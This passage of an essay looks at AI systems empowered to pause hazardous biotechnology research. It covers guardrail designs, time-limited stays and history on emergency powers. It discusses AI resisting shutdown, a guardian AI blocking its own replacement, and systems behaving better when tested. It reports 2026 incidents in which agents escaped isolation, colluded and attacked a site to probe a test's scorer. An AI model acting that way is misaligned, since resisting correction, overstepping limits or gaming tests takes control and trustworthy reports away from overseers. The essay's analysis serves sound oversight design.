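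Agents from different countries could also interpret a treaty's wording differently. If the treaty bans "steps towards a mirror cell", one country's agent may refuse to make a mirror ribosome while another's makes it for drug research. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the normal international rules for interpreting treaties, or writing special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. It also argues that the country deploying an agent should be legally responsible for what the agent does. The proposal doesn't yet cover agents that private companies use, which is a large omission for biotechnology.

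### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to separate estimating danger from acting on it. His proposed "Scientist AI" would predict how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues suggested using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and the guardrail would reject the action if that chance was above a threshold. This proposal uses AI to check other AI systems, but a similar filter could check a laboratory's DNA orders.

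*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact rule. People define the harm they want to avoid. The predictor then estimates the probability of that harm, p, both if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It converts each estimate into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen amount, α.

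Because log-odds mostly track relative increases, this rule can block a small added risk and allow a much larger one. With α = 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the chance of an outbreak from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, because the log-odds increase by 0.69. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 10 to 15 per cent, which adds 50 times as much risk but increases the log-odds by only 0.46. The rule is therefore most permissive when the situation is already dangerous. Designers could fix this by also limiting the absolute increase.

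Small risks can also accumulate. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of disaster by 0.4 and the effects add up, all ten pass, but together they raise a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster to about 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the whole system a risk budget to divide among its answers.

Bengio and colleagues' case for trusting the predictor starts with its training, which would reward it for explaining a fixed body of evidence and never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in training would favour those few. By their theorem, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training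 performance before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice.

The theorem covers hidden aims but not honest mistakes that come from too little data, which would be the main difficulty with mirror bacteria. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which is usually true of a chatbot's answer but less so of an order that halts vaccine research.

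*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes experiments with an earlier version that illustrate the problem of thin evidence. The guardrails were tested on a simulated agent that could earn rewards or die. One used the most pessimistic estimate from any theory that still seemed plausible. It rejected almost every action when it counted many theories as plausible, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With few plausible theories, it rejected hardly anything and the agent often died. Many alarming theories about mirror life are still plausible, so such a guardrail, if set cautiously, might stop nearly the whole field.

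| Design | What triggers it | How long it lasts | If no human acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that needs a public answer | The system judges a plan dangerous | No stop | Work continues | The recipient can simply say no |
| Thirty-day stay | Waiting would create a security risk | 30 days | The stop lapses | Someone may repeat it, or one country may end it too early |
| Treaty-Following AI | An instruction would breach a treaty | As long as the treaty forbids the action | The agent keeps refusing | People and other agents can still do the work |
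| Scientist AI guardrail | Estimated added harm reaches a threshold | One answer or action | The action stays blocked | Thin evidence or a badly defined harm |

### One case from flag to audit

A temporary stay suits the university's review system best, because advice alone may come too late and no treaty on mirror life exists for an agent to follow. The procedure could work like this:

1. Flag. On day 0 the system reads the plan and identifies the dangerous step, which is assembling mirror molecules into a cell that can copy itself. It records its estimates of the danger, the harm and the lost benefit.
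2. Stay. It orders a 60-day stop on that step only. The team can still make individual mirror molecules for drug research, and staff can still do everything needed to keep existing samples contained.
3. Disclosure. By day 2 the laboratory receives an outline of the reasons, and a human panel with security clearance receives all of them. If the agency misses this deadline, the stay ends.
4. Hearing. By day 30 the panel hears from the laboratory, an independent biologist, and an advocate for the people whom an escaped organism could harm.
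5. Expiry or renewal. The stay ends on day 60 unless the panel votes to renew it for up to six months and states what it expects to learn in that time. The panel can do this twice. The system cannot order another stay on the same plan without new evidence.
6. Appeal. The laboratory can challenge a renewal before a separate tribunal, and the advocate can challenge an expiry. The tribunal has 14 days to decide, and the dangerous step stays on hold until then.
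7. Audit. A year later, outside auditors examine a sample of the system's stays and clearances, including this one.

The hearing could establish why the team wants a whole cell, though it would probably not settle how a mirror bacterium would spread. If the team wants to produce mirror drugs, the biologist may know a way to make them chemically, and the team could continue without the dangerous step. If the team wants the cell itself, the panel has little reason to expect another six months to settle anything, and it should renew the stay only to give a parliament time to decide whether to ban the work.

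If the stay were renewed both times, the parliament would have about 14 months, far less than the White House needed for its rules on virus research. The later audit can show whether the agency met its deadlines, whether the stay covered more work than necessary, and whether the same research moved abroad.

### If nobody decides

Panels miss deadlines and parliaments run out of time, so someone has to choose in advance whether a suspension lapses or continues when no decision has been made on it. If suspensions lapse by default, fewer safe technologies will stay blocked, but more dangerous ones will go ahead.

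In the earlier example of 10,000 projects, the system flagged about 100 safe projects and 9 dangerous ones. Suppose the panel fails to decide a fifth of these, or about 20 safe projects and 1.8 dangerous ones on average. If undecided stops lapse, the loss from missed dangers is 1.8 × 1,000 = 1,800. If they persist, the loss from abandoned safe projects is 20 × 200 = 4,000. Under the same stopping rule as before, lapsing is the better default with these figures, but persisting becomes better once the loss from each missed danger exceeds about 2,200.

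MIRI's two drafts use opposite defaults. In the earlier one, a country had to declare any medium-sized training run to the international agency, and the run was approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, either to object or to say it needed longer. Under the final text, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, so it can't go ahead if either side doesn't respond. Both drafts also let the agency pause a training run until it considers the run safe. The Director-General's emergency changes lapse, but a pause on a particular run can last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone, and anyone who accepts that estimate of the harm should prefer a stop that persists.

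The default also affects how people behave. If stops lapse by default, a laboratory gains by stalling, for example by delivering 5,000 pages of evidence on day 55. If they persist, panel members who oppose the technology gain by staying away to prevent a quorum. A fair rule would extend the deadline by the length of any delay the laboratory caused, and let the panel decide without members who fail to attend.

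If the panel reaches no decision on mirror bacteria, it would probably be best to let the team resume only work that it can later undo, such as making and testing single molecules. Assembling a living cell would still need a human signature. This would block little research while keeping the irreversible step on hold, but it is only possible when someone can clearly identify that step.

### Taking the authority away

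Even if a single vote can revoke the system's authority, the agency may no longer have enough staff to do the work itself. A system that reviews 10,000 projects a year handles about 190 a week. If the remaining staff can review only 50, switching the system off adds about 140 projects to the backlog every week, and officials may keep a faulty system because they can't manage without it. The agency could test beforehand whether it can manage by switching the system off for a week each year.

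A more capable system might also resist correction or shutdown. Rost, following Nate Soares and colleagues, defines corrigibility as accepting both even when there is an incentive not to. That incentive exists because a system can usually do more towards a goal if it stays switched on. If an AI judge aims to prevent disasters and predicts that its replacement will miss more of them, it has a reason to keep its position, even if it doesn't fear death or want power.

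Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown doesn't easily solve this. If it expects to score 10 points by continuing, a reward of 8 for shutting down leaves it with a reason to resist. A reward of 12 gives it a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by ordering something absurd. A reward of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the off switch working. Today's models don't have a simple score like this written into them, so people have to test whether they resist. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown when they had unfinished objectives.

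Rost considers three ways in which a superintelligence might remain corrigible. It might genuinely value accepting limits, but ensuring that it does is itself the alignment problem. Its design might make it impossible to evade the limits, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might not be capable enough to evade them, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. He also allows that it might conclude it should accept control, because people's trust would help it govern.

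A university's review system could realistically be made unable to evade its limits. It could read plans and fill in a form without internet access, passwords or control of any equipment, and engineers could then shut it down whatever its aims were. Each time someone connects the system to another tool to make it more useful, this protection weakens, so the agency should treat every new connection as an extension of the system's power.

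Good behaviour so far is a weak reason to relax these limits. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that a country's present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and that its intentions may change as its leaders do. Both points also apply to an AI judge. A system that obeys while it can only issue 60-day stays may behave differently once it controls laboratories, and next year's version may differ from this year's. Patell and Guest also discuss making the feared action difficult or impossible, instead of only promising not to take it. Keeping the off switch out of the system's reach is a measure of that kind.

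### How temporary powers grow

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with very broad powers for at most six months, to preserve the constitution but not to change it. According to the traditional story, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost says the arrangement worked because dictators were not much more capable than other Romans, belonged to a community that expected them to step down, and could expect to suffer if they didn't.

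The office later lost its limits. After capturing Rome with his army, Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no end date and with authority to rewrite the laws. Julius Caesar held the post for 11 days in 49 BC, then received it for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. The six-month rule was as clear as before, but it failed because nobody could enforce it against a man who commanded the army. A stay that lapses after 60 days has the same weakness if the AI system controls the locks.

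Modern emergency powers usually grow through renewal rather than military force. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019. Presidents therefore largely decide for themselves whether to keep these powers.

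Giving the decision to another body helps less than one might expect. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. It could last only 12 days without parliament's consent, but parliament extended it six times, until November 2017, and put versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. Each extension may have looked prudent, since any member who voted against it risked blame for the next attack. A panel deciding whether to renew a stay on mirror bacteria would be under similar pressure. This is a good reason to cap the number of renewals and to require a new law every few years for the AI system to keep its authority.

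### A guardian that can forbid its replacement

Goertzel's AI nanny would have a mandate to stop people from developing technologies that could keep it from achieving its other goals. Obvious examples include a better AI, a tool for rewriting the nanny's goals and a reliable off switch. If people later discovered a serious flaw in the nanny, its mandate could require it to prevent the research they needed to replace it.

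The mandate has some justification, because a guardian that any hostile group could disable would protect nobody. But because the nanny forecasts what most people would want, it could predict that they would regret replacing it, block research into a replacement, and judge that this respected their wishes. Its promised retirement after 200 years also depends on somebody building a more intelligent successor, which the nanny would have good reason to treat as a threat until it retired.

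A safer mandate would exempt any technology that authorised human overseers use to inspect, correct or replace the system. An attacker might impersonate those overseers, so the exemption would need strong security. A simpler solution for the university's review system is to give it no say over its own successor or the tools that people use to check it.

A guardian that blocked its own replacement might last a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all the mental work humans can) would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its goals and of the minds that understood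 them, and consult those copies whenever a new question came up.

Digital copying could help an institution preserve its goals for a very long time. Suppose it keeps five copies of its goals, each with a one in a thousand chance of corruption in any year, and annually repairs any copy that differs from the majority. The goals would be at risk only if at least three copies were corrupted in the same year. If the failures were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 100 million each year, or about 1 per cent over a million years. War is a more serious threat than corrupted data, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could defend itself if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means.

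They claim that such lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen, and a system that can only pause laboratory work is far from capable of it. But if they are right, people could lose a way of taking back power that they have always been able to count on. Caesar's dictatorship for life lasted only a few weeks because he could be killed. If the nanny had a copy in every major data centre and the power to defend them, people could not count on outliving or overthrowing it.

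### Did AI systems keep to their limits in 2026?

In two well-known cases, AI systems did not stay within the limits set for them. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

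These cases show that telling a capable agent where to stop isn't enough, even at a leading company with strong reasons to make it obey. They also show that agents can cooperate to go past their limits, which is worrying for any plan that relies on several AI judges to check one another. The July attack also raises a concern about training, because a review system that learns to score well on past cases might learn to exploit the scoring, for instance by stopping whatever its examiners tend to find alarming.

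But both cases involve general-purpose AI that can take long series of actions, and the July agents were working on a hacking test. A system that reads research plans and returns a form has far fewer ways to exceed its authority. Neither case shows a system keeping power after people decided to take it back, and OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. There is also no reliable count of how often similar agents stayed within their limits, because nobody reports those cases.

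Evidence about a purpose-built review system would have to come from testing that system. An agency could give it chances to exceed its authority, such as access to a lock it is not allowed to use, and count how often it takes them. If it took none in 1,000 trials, the agency could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.3 per cent. Over 10,000 reviews a year, that could still mean up to 30 unauthorised actions. The real number could be higher if the system behaved better when it recognised a test, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that some AI systems can do this. The agency would therefore have to keep checking the system's ordinary work for as long as the system held the power.
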